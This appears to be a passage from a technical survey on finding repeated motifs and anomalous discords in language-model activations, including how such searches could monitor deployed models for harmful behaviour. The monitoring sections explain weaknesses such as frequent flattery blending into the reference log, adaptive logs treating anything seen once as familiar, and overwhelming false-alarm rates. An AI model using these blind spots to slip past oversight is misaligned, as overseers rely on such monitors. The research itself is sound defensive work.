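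Part of that improvement follows from the experiment's design, because the inserted state was chosen to produce the right next letter. The grafts also replaced only single states, so they show that the states affect the output. Nobody inserted a whole multi-step chunk to test whether the sequence itself matters.

### Neural chunking in language models

Wu and colleagues switched to two other methods for LLaMA-3-8B, the model used in earlier examples, because clustering each of its 4,096 dimensions separately is impractical.

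**Population averaging** requires a known pattern, such as the word "cheese". It averages the activations at the last token of every occurrence and keeps the dimensions that stay close to this average. Let C be the set of dimensions it keeps, h_C an activation restricted to them, and h̄_C the average. A new activation counts as a match if

‖h_C − h̄_C‖² / d ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the largest deviation among the training examples. The researchers tried 40 tolerances for choosing the dimensions and kept the one that best separated the word from other text.

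The method detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" with few errors at every layer in a second short essay on cheesecake, which shared some phrases with the first. It did better than individual SAE features, but the comparison favours population averaging because it can combine many dimensions. The same approach worked on the 100 most common English words in three models with other architectures, though less reliably for prepositions than for words with specific meanings.

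A more abstract test used short stories about going somewhere for food, buying it, eating it and reacting. From 20 such stories and 13 controls, the method learned a pattern at the ends of sentences. The pattern then appeared in new stories of this type but not in new controls. It still covers only the activation at one token, not the sequence of activations across the story.

Grafting also worked in the language model. Setting the relevant dimensions to their "cheese" values at one token of a prompt pushed the generated text towards cheese. Freezing, which sets those dimensions to zero, could make the model avoid the word even when it would have fit the prompt. The evidence consists of examples for a few words. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions would have shown whether the effect is specific to the word.

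**Unsupervised chunk discovery** needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of K = 2,000 vectors, each with d = 4,096 numbers, by minimising

L = −(1/M) Σ_m max_k cos(D_k, X_m),

where X_m is one of M activations and D_k is a dictionary entry. Each activation pulls its most similar entry towards itself, so the method is a form of clustering by direction. Wu and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each layer while the model read sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma*.

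Each token then becomes one symbol per layer. In early layers, commas tended to share a symbol, as did adjectives, while later layers gave them different symbols. Some symbols closely matched a part of speech, and one type appeared only on possessive nouns.

The symbols leave out most of each activation. At layer 10, the typical cosine similarity between an activation and its best dictionary entry was about 0.5, so the entry accounts for about a quarter of the activation's squared length. Training the dictionaries took about 90 GPU-hours, or nearly three hours per layer. An exact search of a million tokens takes about a minute per layer, so the symbols save no time on a short corpus.

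Unsupervised discovery finds only these single-token symbols. In the February 2025 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues list extending it to multi-token chunks as future work. The later version omits that sentence but doesn't add the experiment. A simple next step would be to run Re-Pair on the sequence of dictionary numbers at each layer.

### How many clusters

With too few clusters, strings repeat by chance. If all symbols are equally common and independent, a 2,000-token text contains on average about 200 pairs of identical four-symbol strings with 10 clusters, and 0.1 with 64. In a million tokens, 64 clusters still give about 30,000 such pairs, while 2,000 clusters give 0.03. Some real symbols are more common than others, so the actual numbers will be higher.

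With too many clusters, similar activations get different symbols, so a real repeated pattern may not appear as a repeated string. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues describe choosing the number of clusters as a trade-off between precision and generality. Alon and colleagues found a similar trade-off on legal text, where 400,000 clusters gave the best predictions if the model searched at every step. When it skipped more than 70% of the searches, fewer, larger clusters did better. On Wikipedia text, 500,000 and a million clusters performed about equally well, and 100,000 was too few.

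Wu and colleagues varied K from 500 to 8,000 at three layers and saw little difference in the loss or in how well the symbols matched parts of speech. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. A large dictionary can contain every entry of a smaller one, so its best possible loss is never higher. If the loss doesn't consistently fall as K grows, training may not be finding the best dictionary. The symbols could also match parts of speech equally well at every K even if the repeated strings changed completely.

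Testing the strings themselves is therefore safer. One can cluster the activations with several values of k and several random starting points, then keep the motifs that appear at the same positions in the text every time.

### Symbols that only relabel the tokens

A cluster may just stand for a group of tokens. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so 2,000 clusters could correspond to classes such as digits, commas and past-tense verbs. Wu and colleagues found parts of speech in early layers, which gives this explanation some support. A repeated string of symbols might then show only that English often puts an article before an adjective and a noun.

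The two sums from the opening example, "7 + 5 = 12" and "8 + 6 = 14", would produce the same string if one cluster contained all numbers and others contained "+" and "=". This match wouldn't show that an addition was repeated, because "7 + 5 = 13" would produce the same string, and so would a program that sorts tokens into types without doing any arithmetic.

One way to measure the problem is to find each token's most common symbol in a separate set of texts, then replace each symbol in the string with the most common one for its token. If grammar induction finds the same motifs in the new string, token identities are enough to explain them. Motifs that disappear depend on context, though that context could be as simple as the previous word.

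One can also subtract each token's average activation across contexts before clustering, so that the symbols describe how an activation differs from that token's average. Estimating this average takes many examples of the token, so for rare tokens it is better to subtract the average for a group of similar tokens.

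## Finding unusual stretches of activations with discords

The matrix profile also shows which windows have no close match. These windows, called discords, could help people find unusual behaviour in a deployed model without labelled examples. Using them to detect rare harmful behaviour would probably produce far too many false alarms, so they make more sense as a way to choose which transcripts to read. Nobody seems to have run a discord search on a language model's activations, although researchers have built other monitors that treat activations as a sequence.

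### The other end of the matrix profile

The lowest values in the matrix profile belong to the motif pair, and the highest value belongs to the discord, so one search finds both. To get a second discord, a program excludes the windows that overlap the first and takes the highest remaining value.

In *DAMP*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) count more than a hundred papers that have used discords on practical problems. Their own search of energy-grid records found a leap-year bug without anyone having to describe it beforehand. The bug was in the program that calculated the sun's angle, and it made the sun appear to stand still on 29 February.

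A discord search on activations is even more sensitive to outlier dimensions than a motif search, because it looks for extremes. Under plain Euclidean distance, a newline token with a massive activation can make its whole window the discord, so the outlier dimensions have to be removed before the search.

### Anomalies that happen twice

If an anomaly occurs twice, each occurrence has the other as a close neighbour, so neither is a discord. Lu and colleagues call this the twin-freak problem. Suppose we again reduce each window to a single number and get, in order, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 15, 50 and 51. The two anomalous windows are 50 and 51.

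| Window | Distance to nearest neighbour | Distance to second-nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 15 | 7 | 9 |
| 50 | 1 | 35 |
| 51 | 1 | 36 |

If we score each window by the distance to its nearest neighbour, the discord is 15 and the two strange windows are the motif pair. The two strange windows score highest when we use the second-nearest neighbour instead. More generally, the distance to the k-th neighbour exposes an anomaly that occurs up to k times. The k neighbours must not overlap one another, or shifted copies of a single match could fill all k places. But a large k also gives a high score to ordinary behaviour that happens to occur only a few times.

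Looking only backwards is another solution. The left matrix profile records each window's distance to its nearest earlier neighbour:

P_left(i) = the smallest D(i, j) over all j ≤ i − m.

In the example, 50 gets a score of 35 and 51 gets a score of 1. The search therefore flags the first occurrence, and an ordinary similarity search can find the rest. Lu and colleagues show a heart recording with a single burst of dangerously fast beats and several extra beats of another kind. The full profile finds only the burst, while the left profile also finds the first extra beat.

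Some newer methods don't use nearest neighbours. *Series2Graph* (Boniol and Palpanas, 2020) reports a graph-based method that finds both single and recurrent anomalies without labels.

### Watching a deployed model

A monitor could compare new activations with a fixed reference log of ordinary use. This comparison is an AB-join, which scores each new window by its distance to the nearest window in the log. Lu and colleagues borrow the idea of a reference log from food manufacturers, who spend a day making a recipe under every condition they expect and keep the recordings as a "golden batch".

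Comparing one new token with a million logged tokens at one layer takes a manageable amount of computation, about 8 × 10⁹ operations, or half of what the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model uses to process the token. With a log of 20,000 tokens, the comparison would take about 1% of what the model uses. Since activations drift with position, the log should include tokens from both early and late positions.

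Filling the log is harder, because a recipe has a limited number of conditions but people ask a language model about almost anything. Lu and colleagues warn that a log with only daytime readings makes an ordinary night look like an anomaly. Similarly, a log without Welsh would make the first Welsh conversation look anomalous. The log must also exclude the behaviour one hopes to catch. If one or two incidents slip in, scoring by distance to the third-nearest neighbour still exposes a repeat, but fifty would make the behaviour look normal.

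The alternative is to compute a left profile over everything the model has processed so far, which needs no curated log and adapts as use changes. In one blood-pressure recording, the patient's heart rate rose when the table tilted. A neural network trained on the period before the tilt raised eight false alarms and missed the one real fault, a brief disconnection, which the left profile found. The drawback of adapting in a language model is that anything the model has done once counts as familiar from then on.

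A left profile also gives early windows higher values, because they have fewer predecessors to match. If the squared distances between unrelated windows have a standard deviation of 5% of the mean, as in an earlier example, the smallest squared distance to 100 predecessors is typically 13% below the mean, and the smallest to 100,000 is 22% below. A fixed threshold would therefore flag too many windows at the start or too few later on. Comparing each window with only a fixed number of its most recent predecessors avoids this. Lu and colleagues suggest such a limit for processes that drift. For example, a machine that runs hot at night would look normal next to readings from midday. A reference log of fixed size also avoids the problem, and no windows drop out of it over time, so it is the better choice for a language model.

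### DAMP and MADRID

DAMP (Discord Aware Matrix Profile) finds the top left-discord without computing the whole profile. It keeps the highest discord score found so far, b, and handles each window in two steps:

1. **Look back.** Search the block just before the window, then a block twice as long, and so on. Stop as soon as an earlier window is closer than b, because the current window can't then be the discord. If the search reaches the beginning without finding one, the window is the new discord and its distance becomes b.
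2. **Look ahead.** Compare the window with a short stretch of what follows, and cross off every later window closer than b. Each of those already has a close enough earlier neighbour.

More than 99.999% of the backward searches on varied real recordings ended in the first block. *Ultra-Fast, Accurate, and Practical Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Time Series Data* (Lu, 2023) reports that DAMP processed eight million heart readings in 22.3 seconds on a desktop computer, or about 359,000 a second. The energy-grid search covered 1.14 billion readings in 2.06 days, or about 6,400 a second.

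Stopping early makes most of the scores approximate. In one recording, DAMP's output has a second peak where the exact score is below average. Only the top discords are reliable, so one can't simply apply an alarm threshold to the other scores. A monitor could instead fix b at the threshold. Every window without a predecessor closer than b would then get an exact score, and the program could dismiss all the others.

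DAMP is a poor fit for activations. Its multidimensional version adds up the distances from each dimension, and two dimensions take about three times as long as one. Even if the time grew only linearly with the number of dimensions, 4,096 dimensions would cut the speed from 300,000 windows a second to 73, and a million tokens would take almost four hours. The matrix-multiplication shortcut does the exact search in about a minute on a GPU. DAMP also relies on finding a close match just before most windows, as in a heartbeat, and activations that jump at every token may have few such matches.

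MADRID, which Lu introduces in the same thesis, finds the discord at every window length in a range. Window length matters as much for discords as for motifs. In eight months of pedestrian counts from a Melbourne street, the top discord moved between three events as the window grew from 8 to 24 hours. In another recording, lengthening a 49-step window by one step made the anomaly's score drop sharply. MADRID saves time by passing information from one length to the next, and it orders the calculations so that a good approximation appears early. MADRID isn't needed for activations compared without z-normalisation, because the exact pan matrix profile described earlier already contains the discord at each length.

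### How discords compare with other detectors

In *Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, Schmidl, Wenig and Papenbrock (2022) collected 158 publications on anomaly detection algorithms and concluded that each approach has its own strengths and weaknesses.

The best case for discords comes from a set of 250 one-dimensional series used in a 2021 competition. Each contains one anomaly, and a method scores a point for placing it roughly correctly. Lu and colleagues report these results:

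| Method | Anomalies located |
|---|---|
| DAMP, after sharpening the data | 63.2% |
| DAMP (left profile) | 51.2% |
| NORMA (compares windows with a selected part of the training data) | 47.4% |
| Full matrix profile | 41.6% |
| Three neural networks | 19.8% to 27.6% |

The gap between the left and full profiles reflects how often twins hide an anomaly. DAMP's inventors ran this comparison themselves. The competition's best entry located 88.4% of the anomalies, but it combined several methods, including the matrix profile, and its code isn't public.

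The data in a newer benchmark, *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, are more like activations. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) recorded 171 measurements a minute from a cloud storage system while deliberately disabling disks, servers and software. They tested 18 detectors on the resulting 215 series. None was a discord method, though one scored each reading by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.

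Detectors trained on normal recordings beat most of those without such training, which is a reason to prefer a reference log. The exception was KMeansAD, which clusters windows and scores each one by its distance from its cluster's centre. It matched the best trained detectors overall and was better at detecting failures that affected the whole system, though the trained detectors were better at detecting subtle faults. Its success is a little surprising, given the problems with clustering overlapping windows. Perhaps distance from a centre can still show how normal a window is, even if the centre represents no real pattern.

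The benchmark also tested whether detectors could identify the measurements responsible, and three of the best did no better than random guessing. For instance, all three scored zero when a single disk failed, which affected only 4 of the 171 measurements. Discord search would probably have similar trouble identifying the responsible dimensions among 4,096, so it can locate an unusual stretch of text but not the part of the network involved.

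### Monitors that read activations as a sequence

The best-documented relative of a discord monitor is a trained detector. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, join the activations from several layers into one long row per token and stack the most recent N rows into a table. They then compute the table's singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, which measure how strongly the rows vary along their main directions, and convert them into eigenvalues:

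λ_i = σ_i² / N.

From these they derive 22 numbers per window. Some describe the largest eigenvalues and the gaps between them. Another is the entropy,

S = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j,

which is low when one direction dominates and high when many contribute equally. Others measure how far the eigenvalues are from those of pure noise. A small recurrent network reads the 22 numbers window by window and learns from labelled examples to tell normal text from abnormal.

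The tests used seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. EigenTrack ranked a random hallucinated answer above a factual one 82% to 94% of the time. It ranked unfamiliar input (legal questions) above familiar input (general-knowledge questions) 85% to 96% of the time. Accuracy fell slowly as the window grew, and windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

These results give little evidence about whether token order matters. Shuffling the rows of a table leaves its singular values unchanged, so EigenTrack ignores order within a window and uses only how the summaries change from one window to the next. A much simpler cosine-distance score, which used no examples of legal questions, did almost as well on unfamiliar input. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa model it reached 92.0%, against 92.4% for EigenTrack, although the gap was wider in the smallest model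 (81.9% against 85.5%). This is encouraging for discords, which also rely on distance and need no labels.

The labels are also a weakness, because an answer counted as hallucinated if it responded to a question unrelated to the accompanying passage. The detector may have learned to detect that mismatch, which is easier than detecting a false statement.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, instead track how activations change from layer to layer. They calibrate their monitor on 200 ordinary examples and report average false-alarm rates of about 12% to 16%.

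### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a monitor scores a million windows a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful windows and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives:

- 10 harmful windows, of which it catches 9
- 999,990 harmless windows, of which it flags about 10,000

About one alarm in 1,100 is real. Checking every alarm for three minutes would take 500 hours a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

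Even the detector in this example is better than the published ones appear to be. If the scores for normal and abnormal cases follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, catching 90% of abnormal cases at a false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a ranking accuracy of 99.5%. Under the same assumption, a detector with EigenTrack's ranking accuracy of 92.4% would catch only about 38% of them at that false-alarm rate.

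Much lower rates are possible on simpler data. Lu hid a subtle anomaly in half of a set of random walks, each a million steps long, and learned a threshold for the discord score from 200 of them. On 128,000 new series, the threshold detected 91% of the anomalies and raised a false alarm in 8.6% of the series without one, or about one per 12 million steps. But every series came from the same simple random process, which varies far less than conversations do, and Lu had adjusted the anomaly's length to produce about 10% errors.

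You can't tell from a small benchmark whether a detector is good enough. Lu notes that one false alarm per million readings would go unnoticed in a test of a few thousand, but at one reading a second it would mean about 31 false alarms a year. Setting a threshold for a false alarm rate of 9 in a million would also take millions of ordinary windows from outside the reference log.

A program can reduce the workload by merging alarms from overlapping windows, since one odd token can trigger up to eight alarms when windows are eight tokens long. It can also pass each alarm to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the transcript. If that check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 100 false alarms remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both react to unusual text.

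### What an alarm is worth

Discords can find anomalies that nobody thought to look for. A probe for deception needs examples of deception, and a trained monitor learns whatever its labels capture, but a discord search needs only a distance measure and a window length. It returns an exact place in the text and the closest ordinary window, so a reviewer can compare the two. On other data, discords have found anomalies that are hard to see by eye, including an abnormal heartbeat that a cardiologist said was at the limit of what he could detect.

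On the other hand, most rare things are harmless. In the energy-grid data, the top discord for wind speed was a stretch of constant readings that matched no reported weather event. On a milling machine, the score rose when the cutter ran into the steel vice, but also whenever it changed direction. For a model, harmless rarities would include a new topic, an unusual file format or a poem in an old dialect. The result that most favours distance-based monitors is their detection of legal questions, which are also harmless.

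Frequent misconduct is a more serious problem because a better threshold can't fix it. If a model flatters users in one conversation out of twenty, the log will contain many similar windows, so the flattery won't stand out as a discord. It might turn up among the motifs instead. Someone would have to recognise the flattery before removing it from the log, and the method would then depend on labels.

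For these reasons, discords seem better suited to choosing which windows to read than to raising alarms. People can read the 50 highest-scoring windows each day. If the nine real cases in the example were spread evenly among the 10,000 alarms, this would find one about every 22 days, and sooner if harmful windows tend to score higher than other rare ones. For known kinds of misconduct, it is more useful to do the opposite, which is to keep a log of past incidents and flag new windows that are close to one of them.

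## Testing whether a motif is a recurring computation

Every sequence, even one of random numbers, has a closest pair of windows, so finding a motif is not enough to show that a computation recurs. The two windows may be close by chance or because the text repeats. Even if neither explains the match, the repeated pattern may have no effect on what the model writes next. The table lists four tests, from weakest to strongest. Nobody seems to have applied these tests to motifs in a transformer's activations, although researchers have tried parts of them on related patterns.

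| Test | Procedure | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Run the same search on surrogate data | Some pair always has to be the closest |
| Text | Compare the motif with repeats in the words alone | The activations only follow a repeated text |
| Known answers | Search data whose repeats the researcher already knows | The search may miss real repeats or return the wrong ones |
| Intervention | Insert or remove the motif and observe the output | The pattern exists, but the model doesn't use it |

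### Ruling out chance

Surrogate data keep some properties of the real sequence but destroy its repeats. If a search with the same settings finds equally close pairs in the surrogates, those properties are enough to explain the motif. The test can rule out only explanations based on the properties the surrogates keep.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rows | Every single activation | All order |
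| Small shuffle | Every single activation and its approximate position | Order over a few tokens |
| Phase-randomised series | Average, variance and autocorrelation | The particular sequence |
| Untrained network | The text and the model's architecture | Everything the model learned |

*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) begins its hierarchy of surrogates with the random shuffle. This is the easiest null to reject because shuffling removes all autocorrelation, so two windows on the same topic will look closer than chance even if no computation recurs.

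A small shuffle is a stricter test. It adds normally distributed noise, scaled by a constant A, to each row's position, then sorts the rows by the result. With A = 5, most rows move by a few tokens, which scrambles an eight-token sequence but leaves topics in place. A motif that scores better in the original data than in the shuffled data depends on the local order of activations, but that order could still come from grammar or copied text.

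Phase randomisation creates surrogate data by splitting each dimension into waves, shifting the waves by random amounts and adding them up again. Every dimension needs the same random phase shift at each frequency to preserve the correlations between dimensions. With separate shifts, the surrogate would have more independent coordinates than the real data. Its closest pair of subsequences would be too far apart, and almost any text would seem to contain a motif. The method also spreads a massive activation over the whole text, so the outlier dimensions must be removed first.

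One control is to run the same text through a copy of the model with random weights, which still produces similar activations for identical tokens. If its closest pair of subsequences is at the same positions as the trained model's, repeated tokens are probably enough to explain the motif. If not, the trained weights matter, but perhaps only because the model learned to represent all digits similarly.

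Pseudo-periodic surrogates, which Tan and colleagues describe for data with strong cycles, are unsuitable for testing motifs. They jump from the current state to a similar one and then follow the original series for a step. A surrogate can therefore pass through the same original stretch twice, which creates an exact repeat in data that should have none.

### A threshold for the best match

As when choosing dimensions, the fair comparison is between the best matches of whole searches. One runs the full search on B surrogates and counts the number b whose closest pair is at least as close as the real one. The p-value is then

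p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

If none of 99 surrogates contains a pair as close as the motif, p is 0.01. For a million tokens, the 99 searches would take less than two hours on the GPU used in the earlier estimates. For a 2,000-token text, the searches themselves take almost no time.

Trying several layers, distance measures or window lengths makes it more likely that a motif will appear significant by chance. If no layer contained a real motif, testing each of 32 layers separately at the 5% level would still produce 1.6 false discoveries on average. To prevent this, each surrogate should be searched with the same layers, measures and lengths, and only its best result across all of them should be kept. Since distance values differ in scale between layers and lengths, one can first express each as the number of standard deviations it falls below the average for its layer and length.

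There is also a statistical reason to match the surrogates closely to the text. Tan and colleagues call a statistic pivotal if it has the same distribution under every process that fits the null hypothesis. The distance between the closest pair is not pivotal, because it depends on the autocorrelation and on how many coordinates vary independently. A threshold set on one text or layer can therefore be wrong for another.

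### From recurrence plots to the matrix profile

Nobody seems to have tested the recurrence plots described earlier against surrogates of this kind. Jaca and colleagues put a dot at (i, j) wherever the activations at tokens i and j are closer than a threshold ε.

A diagonal line of m dots is nearly a motif, because if every step has a cosine distance of at most ε, the distance between the two windows is at most mε. The matrix profile at the first window can't exceed that value either, provided the match lies outside the exclusion zone. However, a window distance below mε doesn't guarantee an unbroken line. With ε = 0.3, an eight-step match with seven distances of 0.2 and one of 0.5 has a total of 1.9, below 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, but its line on the plot is broken. The plot shows every close pair of tokens but not how close they are, while the matrix profile gives the exact distance but only for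 each window's nearest neighbour.

Jaca and colleagues chose ε so that dots filled a fixed share of each plot, which was 3% when they compared layers. The first layer's plot had mostly isolated dots and few of the short diagonals found in deeper layers. The plots come from the same text, so repeated tokens alone probably can't explain the difference, and this is some evidence for recurring computation.

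Persistence could instead explain the short diagonals, without any repeated sequence. The plots also contain blocks along the main diagonal, where the activations stay in one region, often until the subject changes. Suppose a 2,000-token text has ten topics of 200 tokens each. If 30% of the pairs within a topic are close, and none between topics, the dots fill 3% of the plot. Even if the dots within each block are independent, they should form more than 400 diagonal runs of five. The same number of dots scattered over the whole plot would produce about 0.05 such runs.

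A small shuffle would test this directly, because it leaves the blocks roughly in place. Jaca and colleagues instead compared their plots by eye with plots of periodic motion, white noise, Brownian motion and a standard chaotic system. They checked the wording behind the regular patterns in their plots, but not behind the shorter diagonals.

A related study counts recurrences in a model's predictions. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, represent each token position by the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token. They then measure S(ε), the share of pairs of positions closer than ε, and fit the rule

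S(ε) ∝ ε^d,

where d is the correlation dimension. For well-trained models reading encyclopedia articles on philosophy, d settled near 6.5. For randomly shuffled text it was typically above 10. Halving the threshold therefore cuts the number of recurrences by a factor of about 90 in the articles, and by more than 1,000 in the shuffled text.

This shows that word order shapes how predictions recur, but not that computations recur, since a model can reach the same prediction in different ways. Du and Tanaka-Ishii interpret a recurrence as a "textual skip", a stretch of text that could be cut without much effect on what follows. They also joined several consecutive prediction vectors, as a window does, which hardly changed the dimension once they accounted for noise. That is mild evidence against the need for windows, but the dimension summarises all pairs of vectors, so a rare motif would barely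 affect it.

### Comparing the motif with the text

A motif that passes the surrogate test may still come from a repeated phrase. After removing copied passages and shared openings, one can measure how much of the remaining similarity the words explain. This can be done by fitting a simple regression on a sample of window pairs, predicting activation distance from the number of identical tokens, the similarity of the tokens' average activations, and the gap between the windows. Ranking all pairs by how far their actual distance falls below the predicted distance gives a list of motifs that the words explain less well.

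Pairs of prompts written to separate computation from wording give a more direct test. Suppose one text contains "8 + 6 = 14" twice. The model has to calculate the first answer but could copy the second. Another text contains "Eight plus six is fourteen" but not the sum in digits, so the tokens are different but the model probably does the same addition. If the motif reflects the computation, the activations for the two calculated sums should be more similar to each other than either is to those for the copied sum. If it reflects the wording, the activations for the two sums in digits should be the most similar. However, nobody can be certain when the model copies and when it calculates.

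Longer motifs need a different comparison, because two passages can make the same kind of move in different words. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, provide a good text-only baseline. Their program reads only the written reasoning of 12 models on eight benchmarks, 44,662 traces in all. It takes the first three words of each sentence, such as "let me check", and keeps openings that occur in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks and consist of common words. It then clusters the 5,464 remaining openings by meaning into seven groups, which Lee and colleagues call operators:

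- initiating ("let me think")
- qualifying ("but the problem")
- grounding ("the question is")
- inferring ("so the answer")
- hypothesising ("for example if")
- backtracking ("wait no")
- constraining ("now we need")

Three language models acting as judges assigned new passages to the right group 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The groups also follow one another in patterns. For example, backtracking most often leads to initiating. The program learned the groups in under five minutes without using any activations, so a search on activations adds nothing if it only finds that "wait" tends to come before "let me check".

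To test whether a motif adds information beyond the operator labels, one can compare its members with other passages that have the same operators in the same order. If the members are no closer to each other than to those passages, the operator sequence explains the motif. A motif could also be useful by distinguishing passages that share a label. On one science benchmark, a judge classified 85.4% of 1,294 backtracking events as rechecks of a single detail and 1.6%, about 21 events, as changes of strategy. A motif that picked out those 21 would make a distinction that the backtracking label does not.

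Motifs can also be tested as predictors of correctness. A small model that read only the operator sequence ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one on the same problem 70% of the time. Adding motifs to this model and testing it on new problems would show whether they contain further information about correctness. But the traces for each problem came from different models, which a classifier could identify very well from operators and phrases, so part of the 70% may come from recognising the stronger models' traces. A test on activations should compare several attempts by one model at the same problem.

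A text-only search can also find longer motifs. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) label stretches of 80 to 250 tokens with one of nine types of move, such as "compute" and "check", and count every run of 2 to 15 labels. After they trained a model on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning, the run check–compute–check–compute–check, which covers at least 400 tokens, became 3.4 times as common in its answers to hard mathematics problems. For reasoning motifs of that length, labels are probably a better starting point than activations.

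Neither method suits windows of 4 to 32 tokens. Lee and colleagues' operators can't label anything shorter than a sentence, and the team has tested them only in English. For windows this short, the fairer baseline is the earlier one, which replaces each symbol with the most common symbol for its token.

### Scoring a search with known answers

Even a perfect result on the first two tests doesn't show how many repeats the search missed. Measuring that requires data with known repeats and a way to score the result. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues supply both for ordinary time series.

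Their score, PROM (Precision-Recall under Optimal Matching), works in three steps:

1. **Match single occurrences.** The overlap of a returned window with a true one is the number of steps they share divided by the number of steps they cover together. A match requires more than 0.5. An eight-token window can therefore be off by at most two tokens.
2. **Match whole motif sets.** The program pairs each true set with at most one returned set, so that the total number of matched occurrences is as large as possible.
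3. **Count the errors.** The matches give the precision P and the recall R, which the F1 score combines as 2PR / (P + R).

In their example, two true sets contain seven and five occurrences, and the search returns three sets:

| | Returned set 1 | Returned set 2 | Returned set 3 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True set 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True set 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Matches nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 | |

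The best pairing joins true set 1 with returned set 1, and true set 2 with returned set 3. It recovers nine of the twelve true occurrences, so recall is 75%. Returned set 3 also contains three wrong occurrences, so precision is 9/12, or 75%. Returned set 2 is unpaired. Counting its three occurrences as errors lowers precision to 60%, but the user can choose to ignore the set as a possible off-target pattern. It makes sense to report both precision figures for activations, because nobody can label every repeat in them.

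The accompanying benchmark, TSMD-Bench, joins short labelled recordings, such as spoken digits and hand gestures, into longer series. Recordings with the same label form a true motif set. If A and B are the repeating types, a series might run A C A F B D A E B, with a one-off recording between any two repeats. Without these separators, A followed by B could become a repeated pattern that the labels omit.

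Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues tested 11 methods on 14 datasets, with 200 test series in each. Their own method, LoCoMotif, ranked first by a statistically significant margin. STUMPY's motif search, the Re-Pair version of GrammarViz and Motiflets followed, with average ranks of about 3.5. GrammarViz's result is encouraging for symbolic methods, which some researchers had criticised as imprecise. VALMOD ranked low, perhaps because no dataset had the kind of length variation it handles best.

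These rankings may not carry over to activations. The recordings had at most 24 dimensions. Each method also used information that someone searching activations lacks: the true motif length or a range of lengths, and labelled examples for tuning its other settings.

To support their complaint that patterns planted in random walks are too easy to find, the researchers also hid gesture-like shapes in such series and wrote a simple program that discarded everything resembling a random walk. It scored an F1 of 0.98 without comparing any two windows. Similarly, a program that only recognises arithmetic could find all ten sums planted in an encyclopedia article, so the text between the repeats should contain other calculations.

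### Building such a test for activations

There seems to be no equivalent of TSMD-Bench for activations. The simplest substitute is to add the same eight-step numerical pattern to two distant windows of real activations and vary its strength. If the pattern makes up a fraction f of each window's variance and the rest is unrelated, the squared distance between the windows falls by the same fraction. In the earlier example with 100 independent coordinates per token, the closest unrelated pair was 23% closer than average, so the search would start to find the pattern at about f = 0.23. Measuring this threshold for each layer would show how strong a repeat must be for an empty result to count as evidence against it, although it wouldn't show what a real computation looks like.

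Planting the computation in the text is more realistic. The text could follow the TSMD-Bench layout, with column additions and unit conversions repeated using new numbers each time and separated by one-off tasks. PROM could then score the search. However, the labels describe the task, which may not match how the model computes the answer. If the model solved one addition from memory and another step by step, the search would be right to separate them but would score lower for doing so.

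Researchers can test a motif search on a small transformer with a short program compiled into its weights, because they know exactly which steps the network repeats and where. A search that fails on such a network is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is weaker evidence that the search will work on a language model, because a compiled network may keep each variable in its own dimensions, which makes repeats unusually easy to find.

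### Inserting or removing a motif

A pattern can pass all the earlier tests without affecting the output. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They studied latent reasoning models, which feed some of their activations back in as input instead of writing out every step. Other researchers had seen patterns in these activations, called "latent thoughts", that looked like a graph search or like intermediate results on a scratchpad.

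Aswal and colleagues trained two such models, Coconut and CODI, from the small language model GPT-2. They also trained a control on the same lessons as Coconut, but with fixed "pause" tokens in place of the fed-back activations. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and its scratchpad positions matched correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's, so the feedback can't be producing these patterns. The paper's introduction also mentions such patterns in untrained models, but ordinary GPT-2 without training on the tasks scored near zero in both experiments.

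They then removed the latent thoughts at test time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Graph task | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, lessons partly mixed up | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-token control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the graph task, Coconut's continuous thoughts contained the search pattern but made almost no difference to its accuracy. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts made most of its correct answers wrong.

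Removal shows only whether the model can manage without something. To measure influence, Aswal and colleagues used activation patching, which needs three runs. The clean run uses the original problem, the corrupted run uses a different one, and the patched run uses the different problem with some activations copied from the clean run. The effect is

1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted,

where KL measures how far a run's predictions are from the clean ones. A value of 1 means the patch fully restores the original predictions, and 0 means it does nothing.

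On the graph task, patching the thoughts restored nothing. On arithmetic, patching all of them together restored more than any other patch in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, while patching single thoughts had small effects. In the version of Coconut with mixed-up lessons, the thoughts strongly influenced the answers even though the model did better without them, so a removal test that measures only lost accuracy would have missed that influence.

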